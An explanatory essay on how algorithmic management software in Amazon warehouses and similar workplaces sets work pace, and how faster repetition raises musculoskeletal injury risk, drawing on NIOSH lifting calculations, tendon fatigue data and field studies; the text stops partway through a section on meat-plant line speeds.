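# Making Algorithmic Managers Bear the Injury Costs of the Pace They Set

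## How software sets the pace of work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor and evaluate people's work, with or without a human manager approving each decision. The practice developed on platforms such as Uber, whose app matches drivers with passengers. Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues report in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026) that it has since spread rapidly into logistics, retail and healthcare. It does not require artificial intelligence, and can be as simple as a program that counts barcode scans and compares the count with a number in a spreadsheet.

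Algorithmic management software takes over the work of the foreman and the shift supervisor. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, list its duties as assigning tasks, drawing up schedules, checking that work gets done, judging performance, handing out rewards and penalties, and even dismissing workers. In the systems they describe, phones, tablets and handheld scanners record what workers do and send the records to a central system, which returns instructions and feedback to the same devices. When the instructions include a speed or the feedback includes a threat, the worker is under an imposed pace, meaning a work speed set by a machine, a target or the prospect of discipline rather than by the worker.

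### The control loop in an Amazon warehouse

Amazon's fulfillment centers, the warehouses where workers shelve goods and pack customers' orders, are unusually well documented. Much of the detail comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, the US Senate's labor committee, wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders after an eighteen-month investigation. The report is openly hostile to Amazon and relies on 135 interviews with workers who came forward rather than being randomly sampled. Amazon handed over only 285 documents. The speeds workers quote are therefore less reliable than the descriptions of the system in Amazon's own letters and screens. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses and followed workers' online forums between 2020 and 2022.

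The loop starts with a target rate, the output per hour that the employer expects of a worker. The actual rate is what the worker achieves. Both are called "rate" on the warehouse floor, which causes some confusion. Targets differ by building, job and season. Seven stowers, who move goods from bins into robot-carried shelving, gave the Committee targets between 220 and 350 items an hour. Three of four pickers, who take the goods out again, said 350, and the fourth said 450. At the SmartPac machine, which heat-seals envelopes, the usual target was 600 an hour, or one envelope every six seconds. This adds up to 5,400 envelopes in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. A photograph of a whiteboard in one warehouse also shows a target of 600.

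Next the system assigns the work. A worker logs in by scanning the barcode on her badge, and the system then records who is working, what they are doing and where. It gives a picker a route through the shelves, item by item. A picker told Cheon and Erickson that the software at one warehouse gave a route to someone else if its picker logged out for about five minutes.

Amazon also times every scan, and uses a manufacturing term, takt time, for the seconds between one scan and the next. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less, including time spent stretching, going to the restroom and dealing with a faulty machine. Another had seven seconds. A packer near St. Louis received a card that split her job into steps and allowed 37 seconds for all of them, from fetching the box to putting it on the line, whether the order held one item or thirty.

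Amazon records longer gaps separately. Under its definitions, a worker accumulates "unknown idle time" when logged on but inactive, or when logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason. A worker with more than an hour of it in a shift has "time off task". In 2020 the trigger was only five unplanned minutes between scans.

The next step is flagging and discipline. Each week the company compares a worker's performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest five percent can receive an automatic writeup, a formal step towards dismissal. Amazon confirmed the five percent figure in September 2024 and said that few people lose their jobs this way. It also said the system covers only a minority of fulfillment center workers, namely entry-level staff with at least 160 hours at the company who spent at least five hours that week on the job in question.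 Amazon had suspended these writeups in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. It resumed them that October for the slowest three percent and later returned to five percent.

Even if everyone in the building speeds up by a tenth, a ranking of this kind still has a slowest twentieth. In 2020, according to Amazon's documents, the automatic writeup went only to people in the bottom five percent whose actual rate was also below half the target, so a packer working at 60 percent of target would not get one. The Committee could not establish whether the half-target condition still applies. If it does not, one eligible worker in twenty is exposed to a writeup every week, however fast the building runs.

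Amazon sets performance targets for its workers but rejects the word "quota" for them. It said in 2022 that it had no quotas, and in 2024 that it had no "fixed quotas". The latter may be literally true, since the numbers vary by building and season. A letter it sent to members of Congress in 2020 describes "target performance expectations". A screenshot from Apollo, the program that guides supervisors through their checks on workers, shows that Amazon expected a stower to be able to name her rate (250 units an hour) and her takt time (12 seconds). Because she must know these numbers by heart and a supervisor asks her about them, they will affect her pace whatever Amazon calls them.

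Supervisors still decide a fair amount, including which idle minutes to excuse. In one case from December 2023, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time said he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. Cheon and Erickson found managers correcting false records after a scanner had logged someone out, and manually entering work that scanners miss, such as restocking stations. Several of their interviewees thought it wise to stay on good terms with the manager for this reason. One said that managers also edited the records to hide hours that would have made their own throughput look poor.

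Software also directs the low-level managers. Apollo lists the checks that each of them must complete in a day, and two such managers told the Committee that the checks were aimed at the slowest workers and that their own bosses held them to completing them. When a building misses its daily goals, its managers must explain the failure to regional leadership. Supervisors can decide which excuses to accept, but they seem to have little say over the target itself, since many of the daily goals come from Amazon's corporate systems. Saying that software sets the pace is shorthand, because someone at the company chose the target, the percentile and the penalty. Any cost charged to "the algorithm" can therefore only fall on the company that runs it.

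### Machine, target and delivery promise

A conveyor sets pace physically. On an assembly line or in a meat plant, the next piece arrives whether or not the worker has finished the last one, and the worker can only keep up or let it pass. A target sets pace through consequences. A picker can slow down at any moment, and learns the consequences from the screen, a supervisor or the next weekly ranking. A target is harder to inspect than a belt, which anyone can time with a stopwatch, because it can differ between two workers standing side by side and its force depends on how much they fear missing it.

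Targets are also averages, so people can end up working in bursts. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees explained that a 15-minute break counted against the hourly rate, so people worked faster afterwards to make up for it. Someone who averages 250 an hour over a shift can spend parts of it working well above that rate.

A delivery promise acts from further back. Once a retailer has promised next-day delivery, it has fixed both the number of parcels and the deadline, and what remains is simple division:

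required pace = parcels due ÷ (workers × hours)

Suppose 45,000 parcels must leave a building within nine working hours. Twenty packers would each have to pack 250 an hour. If four of them call in sick, the other sixteen must each pack about 312, unless staff from elsewhere fill in or some parcels ship late. The required pace can therefore rise by a quarter without anyone deciding that it should. Takt time, in its original factory sense, expresses the same relation in seconds, as the interval between units that will just satisfy demand.

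In a large warehouse, the three kinds of pressure combine. The delivery promise sets the volume of work, the volume and staffing imply a target for each worker, and the conveyor carries the resulting work past each station. Workers on the forums that Cheon and Erickson followed described a picking standard of a little over 200 an hour for new hires and 420 in peak season. If a rule caps the target but leaves the promise and the headcount alone, the pressure may therefore return from another source.

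### How common these systems are

Published figures run from one worker in twenty to nine firms in ten. Most of that gap is a matter of definition.

The high figures for use of algorithmic management come from employers. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey, first published in February 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. But the survey counts a firm as a user if it has any one of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time. Only 14 percent of firms across the six countries used tools that penalize poor performance. The American result is harder to dismiss, because more than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had ten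 or more of the 15.

Workers gave lower numbers in a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025, reported in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025). Software automatically allocated the working hours of 24 percent of workers and the tasks of 21 percent, and ranked 12 percent against their colleagues. Only 5 percent said that a digital device determined the speed of their work; the share was 12 percent in Poland and 1 percent in Italy and Austria. A companion brief, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), reports that about 7 percent of EU workers had cameras, sensors or trackers following their location while software directed their work, which is the combination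 that most resembles a warehouse.

The 5 percent figure may well be too low. The question was whether a device sets the speed automatically, and a packer who reads her target off a whiteboard or hears it from a supervisor could honestly answer no, even if software set it. Some of the Amazon workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed had to work out for themselves how the company counted their output. The survey also leaves out the United States, where managers report the heaviest use of algorithmic management.

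Software that sets the pace of work appears to matter more than software that draws up rosters. Using the same European data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that tools directing tasks and pace had the strongest links to reduced discretion and more intense work. These are associations at one point in time, and firms may well install such tools where work was already intense. Close timing also extends beyond manual jobs. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) cites a European survey of online platform workers, three-quarters of whom reported constant time tracking. They work at screens, so the survey is better evidence of how far time tracking has spread than of conditions in physically heavy jobs.

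### Where injuries fall outside the loop

The injuries at issue are mostly musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), meaning damage to muscles, tendons, nerves, joints or spinal discs. Common examples are back strains, torn rotator cuffs (the tendons around the shoulder) and carpal tunnel syndrome (a compressed nerve at the wrist). A single bad lift can cause an MSD, but many develop through repeated strain. The risk depends on posture, force, the number of repetitions and the hours spent at the task, and a target rate directly affects the number of repetitions.

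Official injury statistics in the United States count recordable injuries, which are those the law requires employers to log, usually because they need more than first aid. A sore wrist that gets only first aid is not counted. To compare workplaces of different sizes, statisticians multiply the year's recordable cases by 200,000 and divide by the total hours worked. Because 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, the result is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. Amazon's warehouse in Spokane, Washington, had a rate of 27 in 2023, the highest in the company, by the Senate HELP Committee's calculation.

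In economics, an externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. The textbook example is a factory whose owner gains from each extra hour of production while its smoke dirties the neighbors' washing. Internalizing the cost means making the decision-maker bear it or take it into account, for example through a charge on smoke or a legal duty to compensate. Work injuries are a partial externality because the employer pays some of the cost, while injured workers, their families and public programs pay the rest.

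A spreadsheet that one worker gave the Senate HELP Committee contains thousands of data points from a single day in a single building, including units per hour for each worker, takt times, time on task and the cost of moving each unit. If a manager slows the work down, the loss appears in these figures the same day, and someone will ask about it. The benefit is fewer injuries, which take longer to appear. One former worker, who started on the day his warehouse opened, remembered young and healthy colleagues developing knee and back pain within weeks. Other damage takes years and may surface after the worker has left, in a doctor's file or a disability claim that is never linked to the scan data. By then thousands of shifts may have contributed, and no one can tell which ones did.

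The company's pace-setting system lacks information about injuries, because output data arrives every few seconds while injuries are recorded later and elsewhere. The company also lacks part of the incentive to prevent injuries, because other people pay some of the cost. Linking the injury log to the scan data would help with the information but would not change the incentive. Charging the company for every injury would supply the incentive, but a company that cannot trace injuries to pace might respond by screening new hires or contesting claims, and leave the target at 250.

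## How faster repetition damages the body

A packer who meets a target of 250 items an hour for nine hours makes 2,250 lifts or reaches in a shift. Whether they injure her depends on the load each movement puts on her tissues, the number of movements, and the time her tissues have to recover. A higher handling rate, meaning more items per worker per minute or hour, adds movements and shortens the pauses between them. It can also increase the load of each movement, because starting and stopping a box takes more force when she swings it faster.

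### Fatigue failure

In engineering, fatigue is the damage that repeated loading does to a material. A paper clip bent back and forth eventually snaps, although no single bend would have broken it. Gallagher and Schall (2017), in *Musculoskeletal disorders as a fatigue failure process*, argue that many MSDs develop this way. On their account, loads well below the breaking point cause small, local damage in a tendon, ligament or disc, and further loads extend it.

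Laboratory tests on human tissue show how steeply the damage rises with force. In an experiment from 1997 that Gallagher and Heberger (2013), in *Examining the Interaction of Force and Repetition on Musculoskeletal Disorder Risk*, use as an illustration, Schechtman and Bader repeatedly pulled 90 tendons from human legs until they ruptured. The results fit the equation

S = 93.98 − 13.13 log₁₀(N)

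where S is the load as a percentage of the tendon's breaking strength and N is the number of pulls it survives. Each drop of about 13 points in S therefore multiplies the tendon's life by ten. The median tendon lasted 6,000 pulls at 45 percent of its strength, 13,000 at 40 percent and 30,000 at 35 percent.

Real work mixes heavy and light loads. To add up their effects, engineers use the Palmgren–Miner rule:

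damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Each n is the number of loads at one level of force, and each N is the number that would cause failure at that level. The material should fail when the sum reaches about 1. Gallagher and Schall imagine a tendon that takes 15 pulls at 60 percent of its strength, 100 at 50 percent and 700 at 40 percent, with assumed lives of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pulls. The damage is 0.015 + 0.010 + 0.007 = 0.032, or about 3 percent of the tendon's life. The 15 hardest pulls do about twice as much damage as the 700 easiest, so a target that counts a paperback and a sack of dog food as one item each is a poor guide to strain.

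Under this rule, a tenth more repetitions at the same force means a tenth more damage per shift. Living tissue heals, though, so only the damage it doesn't repair accumulates. Gallagher and Heberger cite studies in which tendons and ligaments regained about 1 percent of their strength a day after a period without load. As a crude example with invented numbers, suppose a worker's tendon repairs 1 percent of its life each day. She can keep up a job that uses 0.9 percent a day indefinitely. If her target rises by a third, the job uses 1.2 percent a day, and the tendon fails after 500 days of the 0.2 percent surplus. If the target rises by another quarter, the job uses 1.5 percent, and the tendon fails after 200 days. Pain usually starts long before anything ruptures, but the example shows how a modest change of pace could make a tolerable job harmful, and why the harm might not appear until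 a year or more later.

Shorter pauses add to the damage. Gallagher and Schall compare a tissue that is under load for 40 percent of each work cycle with one under load for 70 percent, at the same peak force. The first would last 5,700 cycles and the second 1,423 under a cautious engineering formula, or 19,300 and 12,150 under a less cautious one. Test results usually fall between the two formulas. So a worker who speeds up by cutting out the pauses completes more cycles per shift, and each cycle does more damage.

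Tissue in a testing machine cannot heal or adapt, so experiments on live animals are a useful check. Barbe, Gallagher and colleagues (2013), in *The interaction of force and repetition on musculoskeletal and neural tissue responses*, trained rats to pull a handle for food, two hours a day, three days a week, for 12 weeks. The rats had to pull at 15 or 53 percent of their maximum force, on a cue that came two or four times a minute. The heavy, frequent task usually did the most damage, while moderate tasks led bone, and perhaps muscle, to adapt. However, the experiment did not cleanly isolate the effect of pace, because the rats could pull as often as they liked. By week 12, the heavy "low repetition" group was making 5.8 attempts a minute, compared with 5.0 in the light "high repetition" group.

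The evidence in people comes mainly from workplace surveys. Gallagher and Heberger found 12 studies that let them test whether force and repetition compound each other, and the two did so in 10 of the studies. More repetition usually raised risk mildly or moderately in low-force jobs, and sometimes not at all, but the increase was always steeper in high-force jobs. Most of these studies looked at workers at a single point in time, however, when some of the injured may already have left.

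One of the better studies also followed workers over time, and the follow-up did not show the same pattern. Compared with people in non-repetitive jobs, the odds of developing hand pain were 1.9 times as high in fast, light work, 1.4 times in slow, heavy work and 2.1 times in work that was both fast and heavy. This fits poorly with the fatigue account and matters for people who pack light goods, because it suggests that speed can hurt even when force is low. However, Gallagher and Schall cite a large prospective study in which forceful repetition was the factor most closely tied to carpal tunnel syndrome. There is strong evidence that fast, heavy work is harmful, but whether fast, light work is also harmful remains unsettled.

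### The NIOSH lifting equation

An exposure index is a score computed from force, repetition, posture and duration that estimates the risk of an MSD before anyone is hurt. For lifting, the standard American index comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. Waters, Putz–Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, start from 51 pounds, the most they recommend under ideal conditions, and reduce it for each respect in which the real lift is worse:

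recommended weight limit = 51 lb × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

lifting index = weight of the load ÷ recommended weight limit

Nearly all healthy workers should be able to lift the recommended weight for up to eight hours without added risk of low back pain. An index above 1.0 means the risk is probably higher for some of them.

A packer might lift a 12-pound box with both hands from a 30-inch-high bench to a shelf 20 inches above it, turning slightly as she lifts.

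| Multiplier | What it measures (distances in inches) | Formula | Packer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (HM) | H, the distance of the hands in front of the ankles | 10 ÷ H | H = 15, so 0.67 |
| Vertical (VM) | V, the height of the hands above the floor | 1 − 0.0075 × (gap between V and 30) | V = 30, so 1.00 |
| Distance (DM) | D, how far the load travels up or down | 0.82 + 1.8 ÷ D | D = 20, so 0.91 |
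| Asymmetry (AM) | A, the angle of the load away from straight ahead, in degrees | 1 − 0.0032 × A | A = 30, so 0.90 |
| Frequency (FM) | Lifts per minute, hours of lifting and height of the hands | Published table | Varies |
| Coupling (CM) | How well the hands can grip the load | 0.90 to 1.00 | Fair grip at bench height, so 1.00 |

Without the frequency multiplier, her limit is 28 pounds, more than twice the weight of the box. In the next table, only the number of lifts per minute varies, and the limits use the published multipliers for lifting that lasts more than two hours and up to eight.

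| Lifts per minute | Lifts per hour | Frequency multiplier | Recommended limit (lb) | Index for the 12 lb box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.75 | 21.0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.65 | 18.2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.55 | 15.4 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 240 | 0.45 | 12.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.35 | 9.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 360 | 0.27 | 7.6 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 480 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.13 | 3.6 | 3.30 |
| 11 | 660 | 0.00 | 0.0 | No acceptable load |

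Lifting the box exceeds the limit somewhere between four and five lifts a minute. At 250 boxes an hour, the index is 0.99. If a fifth of the packers call in sick and the rest must each pack about 312 an hour, as in the earlier staffing example, the index rises to about 1.3 with the same box, bench and worker. Doubling the pace also raises the index more when the work is already fast. Going from one lift a minute to two raises it by 15 percent, while going from five to ten raises it by about 170 percent.

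Rushing can also worsen posture. According to Waters and colleagues, one cause of twisted lifting is productivity standards that leave less time per lift. If the packer turns 60 degrees instead of 30 to save a step, her lifting index at four lifts a minute rises from 0.95 to 1.07.

Some real warehouse jobs are far outside this table. In *Declaration*, Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson (2022), expert witnesses for Washington State, report measurements from Amazon's warehouse in Kent. Workers stacking pallets averaged 10.6 lifts a minute, although the equation allowed only three for items of up to 7.5 pounds. Workers scanning outgoing parcels averaged 19, above the maximum of 15 that applies to any load under ideal conditions. In one unloading job, a machine called a destuffer eased some awkward postures but created others and greatly increased the speed of the work. Workers there averaged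 15.6 lifts a minute, too fast for the experts to compute an index. The experts were testifying for one side, and Amazon maintained that its performance measures let people work comfortably and safely, but lift counts are much easier to check than either side's view of what is comfortable.

### Scores for the hands and wrists

The lifting equation does not cover one-handed lifts, and with light goods the back may not be the part most at risk. At Kent, the experts classed stowing, picking and packing single items as hazards to the arms and hands. Ergonomists often use a limit from ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists, for this kind of work.

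ACGIH's *Hand Activity* (2018) plots two quantities against each other. Hand activity runs from 0, for hands that are idle most of the time, to 10, for rapid, steady motion that the worker struggles to keep up. Peak force also runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worker's full strength in that posture. The limit is a sloping line:

highest acceptable peak force = 5.6 − 0.56 × hand activity level

ACGIH recommends general precautions starting at a lower line, the action limit. According to CDC's *Effectiveness of New Guidelines to Prevent Workplace Hand-Wrist MSDs*, the score is the observed force divided by the acceptable force, and it should stay below 1.0. *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) treats scores above 1.0 as high risk.

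Suppose a job needs 30 percent of a worker's strength, a peak force of 3. At an activity level of 4, which means slow, steady motion with frequent brief pauses, the acceptable force is 3.36 and the score is 0.89. At level 6, which means steady motion with rare pauses, the acceptable force falls to 2.24 and the score rises to 1.34. An observer can judge the activity level by eye or compute it with the equation in *A frequency–duty cycle equation for the ACGIH hand activity level*, which uses how often the hand exerts force and the share of time it spends doing so, both of which depend on pace.

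Rempel, one of the Kent experts, recommends counting only exertions above 10 percent of the worker's strength, which would leave out the lightest touches. The limit is meant for jobs with at least four hours of repetitive hand work a day, and *Criteria for Assessing Exposure to Biomechanical Risk Factors* warns that it overstates the risk for shorter tasks.

The Revised Strain Index is a similar measure that multiplies five numbers, one each for the intensity of each exertion, the exertions per minute, the seconds each one lasts, the posture of the wrist and the hours worked per day. Pace affects the score mainly through exertions per minute, and that multiplier rises almost linearly over ordinary working speeds. Someone who works faster may also hold each item for less time, which lowers the score. The score therefore depends on whether the worker speeds up by shortening each grip or the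 gap between grips.

### Do the scores predict illness?

The best test is a prospective cohort study, in which researchers score the jobs of healthy people and then track who falls ill. Garg, Hegmann and colleagues (2012) described the design of one in *The WISTAH hand study*, noting that there had been few such studies of the hand and arm and that earlier evidence was somewhat conflicting.

In a meta-analysis of recent studies, *Association between work-related biomechanical risk factors and the occurrence of carpal tunnel*, Kozak, Schedlbauer and colleagues (2015) found that the risk of carpal tunnel syndrome rises with exposure as ACGIH measures it. Compared with workers below the action limit, the risk was about 1.5 times as high for those between the action limit and the higher threshold limit value, and about twice as high for those above the threshold limit value. These figures are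 based on the limits before ACGIH revised them in 2018.

A large change in speed might matter much more than these ratios suggest. *Action Levels for the Prevention of Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders in the Neck and Upper Extremities* relates disorders to wrist speed. Its statistical model implies that slowing the men with the fastest wrist movements from 55 to 20 degrees a second could cut their prevalence of carpal tunnel syndrome from 18 percent to 1 percent. No one tested this by slowing the men down, and cutting wrist speed by almost two-thirds would transform most jobs.

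The evidence on backs is less clear. In a foreword to the 2021 edition of the NIOSH manual, the agency's director, John Howard, writes that later studies have validated the lifting index as a measure of risk. The older introduction, which NIOSH left in place, still says that the equation "has not been fully validated". Gallagher and Heberger's review reports that the odds of a back disorder were 9.5 times as high in jobs with strong turning forces on the spine and few lifts as in jobs with weak forces and few lifts. The odds were 42.6 times as high in jobs with strong forces and frequent lifts, but the confidence interval for that figure runs from 11 to 165. The data also come from a single point in time and use force and frequency directly, not the lifting index. They support the idea that pace makes heavy lifting worse but don't establish by how much.

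### Skipped precautions and lost breaks

So far the worker has done the same job faster. In practice, she may also drop the parts of the job that protect her.

A tight target can discourage workers from fetching a step stool. In the Kent trailers the experts recorded a lifting height of 82 inches, and above 70 inches the NIOSH weight limit is zero. A stable platform a foot high would bring the hands down to 70 inches relative to the worker's feet, where the vertical multiplier is 0.70. But if fetching it takes 20 seconds and a worker's target allows 12 seconds an item, she falls almost two items behind. A shared lift takes more working time, because it interrupts two people, but halving the load can reduce the damage by much more than half. By the tendon equation, reducing the load from 60 to 30 percent of breaking strength makes the tendon last almost 200 times as long. The gain for the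 spine would be smaller, since it has to carry the upper body as well as the box. These calculations don't show how often workers skip such precautions. One worker at Kent told the experts that "safety is reduced when trying to reach targets", but didn't say which precautions were skipped.

Lost breaks are easier to quantify because the NIOSH rules build recovery into the frequency multiplier. At five lifts a minute over a full shift, the 12-pound box has an index of 1.23. The index falls to 0.54 if the packer lifts for no more than an hour and then does light work for at least as long. It is 0.72 if she lifts for two hours and then does 36 minutes of light work. If she gets only 30 minutes of light work, the rules don't count it as recovery and add together the lifting before and after it, which returns the index to 1.23. Sitting at a desk or watching a machine also counts as recovery, so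 software that fills every slack period with more picking can remove recovery time without changing anyone's official breaks.

Discipline for idle time has a similar effect. Workers at the Kent warehouse reported that time spent on stretches recommended on their screens could lower their rate or count as time off task, according to the warehouse's own safety committee minutes from February 2021. Harrison and colleagues argue that such penalties discourage the pauses that muscles need. When tired muscles have to keep going, muscles less suited to the load take over. Of the 51 workers they surveyed, 61 percent felt at least moderately tired by the end of the day.

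Gallagher and Schall accept that short breaks relieve tired muscles, but damaged tendons and ligaments take weeks, months or even years to heal, so a pause of a few seconds does almost nothing to repair them. Nobody yet knows how much rest a given amount of damage requires.

The pressure itself may also do harm. Gallagher (2022) notes that high psychological demands and low control over one's work are associated with more MSDs, though researchers understand the mechanisms less well than the physical ones. A worker who has a strict target and is threatened with discipline faces both high demands and low control.

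### Why no index gives a safe speed

None of these scores can predict whether a particular packer will get hurt. Tissue strength varies widely from person to person, partly because of age, sex and body size. In an example from Gallagher and Schall, the same load on the spine does more damage per lift to someone whose spine would fail at 6,000 newtons than to someone whose spine would fail at 12,000. Prior injuries also affect a person's risk.

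The packer's index reaches 1.0 at a little over 250 boxes an hour, but nothing changes in her back at that point. Waters and colleagues state that the shape of the relationship between the index and back pain is unknown, so an index of 2 does not mean twice the injuries of an index of 1. The scores are better for comparing two versions of a job, or for finding which part of a lift to change first.

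Newer tools may improve on this. *Fatigue Failure Ergonomics Assessment Tools Advance MSD Prevention Strategies*, by Gallagher, Sesek and colleagues, describes three tools (LiFFT, DUET and The Shoulder Tool) that add up damage across all the tasks in a day, and reports that injuries are more common where the total is higher. These tools would suit a warehouse where people rotate between stations, but they still need an estimate of the force in each movement, which a barcode scan does not supply.

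The NIOSH equation also doesn't cover the speeds and hours that matter most here. It does not apply to very quick lifts, such as one from floor to tabletop in under a second. It gives no weight limits for more than eight hours of lifting a day, and shifts at Kent lasted ten hours.

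## What field studies show about work rate and injury

An exposure index predicts that a packer who speeds up is more likely to be injured. This is hard to check in real workplaces because companies rarely change the pace without changing other things too. A fast warehouse may also handle heavier goods or hire younger people than a slow one, and injured workers may have left by the time a researcher arrives. Some studies deal with these problems much better than others.

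### Surveys of workers

The simplest approach is to ask workers about their jobs and their injuries at the same time. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of this kind, covering 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers. Workers answered eleven questions, and drivers a twelfth, about such things as whether software allocated tasks and shifts, monitored performance or could end someone's employment. The researchers added up the answers and split the scale into three equal bands.

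About 16 percent of the sample had an accident at work in the past year that led to at least a day of sick leave. Such accidents were 1.92 times as common in the high band as in the low one, after adjustment for age, income, length of service and other traits. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.22 to 3.01, because only 84 people were in the high band. Accidents were 1.48 times as common in the middle band as in the low one. Frequent muscle or joint pain was 1.54 times as common in the high band as in the low one.

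The results were less consistent among the 378 warehouse workers than among the 592 drivers. In the warehouses, accidents were clearly more common only in the high band, and there was no reliable link with pain. This may be because the warehouse sample was smaller.

A bigger problem is that the researchers recruited mainly through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and people with back pain who resented monitoring software had more reason than most to click on them. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they knew little about where people worked. A high score might therefore partly indicate that someone works at a parcel firm where the work is punishing for other reasons. The scale also does not measure pace directly, since tracking and automated rostering raise the score even if nobody sets a speed. However, people who answered "to some extent" to almost every question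 counted as having low exposure, which would probably shrink the differences between bands rather than inflate them.

In *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) asked directly about pace. Their University of Illinois Chicago survey reached 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states, again through social media, and they weighted the answers to match the sex and ethnic mix of Amazon's workforce. Of those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53 percent had been injured on the job at Amazon, compared with 38 percent of those who sometimes felt it, 28 percent of those who rarely did and 26 percent of those who never did.

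This is a steep gradient, but the two questions cover different periods. Workers were asked about any injury since they joined, but only about the pressure they feel now. A packer who hurt her shoulder two years ago may find the same target more oppressive because the injury slows her down. The percentages for pressure are also not adjusted for length of service, although 53 percent of people with more than five years at Amazon had been injured, compared with 31 percent of those with less than six months. Of all respondents, 61 percent said they could meet their target without risking their health or safety.

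The main results exclude workers who had already left. Gutelius and Pinto asked a few questions of 307 former workers who had quit. Of these, 12 percent said their main reason was injury or ill health from the job, and another 18 percent said it was the workload or pace. A survey of current staff misses these people, so it makes the job look safer than it is.

### Injury records

Unlike surveys, employers' injury records do not depend on which workers choose to respond, but they miss injuries that nobody logs. Large American employers in hazardous industries send these records to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, which publishes them.

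The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026) uses these records to compare 135 chicken plants. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture began letting some plants run their evisceration lines, which remove the birds' organs, at up to 175 birds a minute instead of 140. The 44 plants that received this waiver had higher injury rates than the rest in every year from 2017 to 2023. The first waiver came after 2017, so something other than the extra speed must explain the difference that year. These plants may have had more dangerous jobs or kept better records. Injury rates fell in both groups over the period.

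The types of injury are more suggestive. In 2023, repetitive motion caused 52.8 percent of overexertion injuries among production workers at plants with waivers and 33.6 percent at the others. The department's summary mistakenly presents these figures as shares of all injuries. Calculated from its tables, repetitive motion's share of all injuries was about 17 percent at plants with waivers and 8 percent at the others, still a twofold difference. However, the department had no data on how fast any plant's line actually ran or how many birds each worker handled.

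In a robotic warehouse, machines bring the shelves to the worker, who walks less and repeats a narrower set of movements. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) found that warehouse robotics was associated with a 40 percent decrease in severe injuries and a 77 percent increase in non-severe injuries. They attribute the increase at least partly to faster work.

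If these percentages reflect the effect of robots, robots reduce the total number of injuries only where more than about two-thirds of injuries were severe beforehand. A warehouse that started with 66 severe and 34 non-severe injuries would end up with about 40 severe and 60 non-severe, the same total. Gutelius and Pinto, who summarize the study, report that Amazon's more robotic buildings had higher overall injury rates. The total cost of injuries could still fall even if their number rose, because a severe injury usually costs far more than a minor one.

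Robots change too many things at once to isolate the effect of pace. The same study found that sprains and strains were more common in busy periods, such as the one around Amazon's Prime Day sale. This is better evidence about pace, because the machinery is much the same in busy and quiet months. But busy months can bring longer shifts and inexperienced recruits as well as faster work, and Burtch and colleagues also point to a loss of variety in the tasks.

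### Logged loads and back pain

In Danish retail warehouses, software tells workers through a headset or a speaker what to pick, and the company keeps a record of what each person has handled. Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues (2024) obtained these records for 85 workers in *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue*. For 21 days, the workers also rated their back pain from 0 to 10 by text message before and after work.

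| Lifted by hand that day | Workdays observed | Extra pain after work (points) | Extra pain next morning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 439 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 500–1,999 kg | 143 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 2,000–3,499 kg | 118 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3,500–4,999 kg | 191 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 kg or more | 50 | 1.26 | 0.97 |

A one-point difference is about the smallest that matters to patients. Most of the increase in pain had appeared by the 2,000–3,499 kg band, with less added at higher loads, perhaps because the people who lift the most are those whose backs can tolerate it.

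This design is better than a one-off survey because the load comes from a log rather than memory and precedes the pain rating, so back pain could not bias the record of how much workers had lifted. But 78 percent of the variation in load was between workers, and 22 percent was between the same worker's heavy and light days. The study therefore mostly compares different people, who may differ in ways that nobody measured, despite adjustments for earlier back pain and many other factors.

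Weight is also an imperfect measure of speed. Workdays averaged 7.7 hours and varied little, so a higher daily total generally meant more kilograms per hour, but the increase could come from heavier goods rather than more of them. A sore back the next morning also doesn't by itself amount to an injury.

### Line speed and handling rate in meat plants

The most detailed measurements of pace come from two studies that the US Department of Agriculture commissioned from the University of California, San Francisco, to find out whether faster slaughter lines endanger workers. Regulators define line speed as the number of animals that pass through evisceration per minute or hour. What a worker's hands experience is the handling rate:

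handling rate = pieces reaching the job per minute ÷ workers sharing the job

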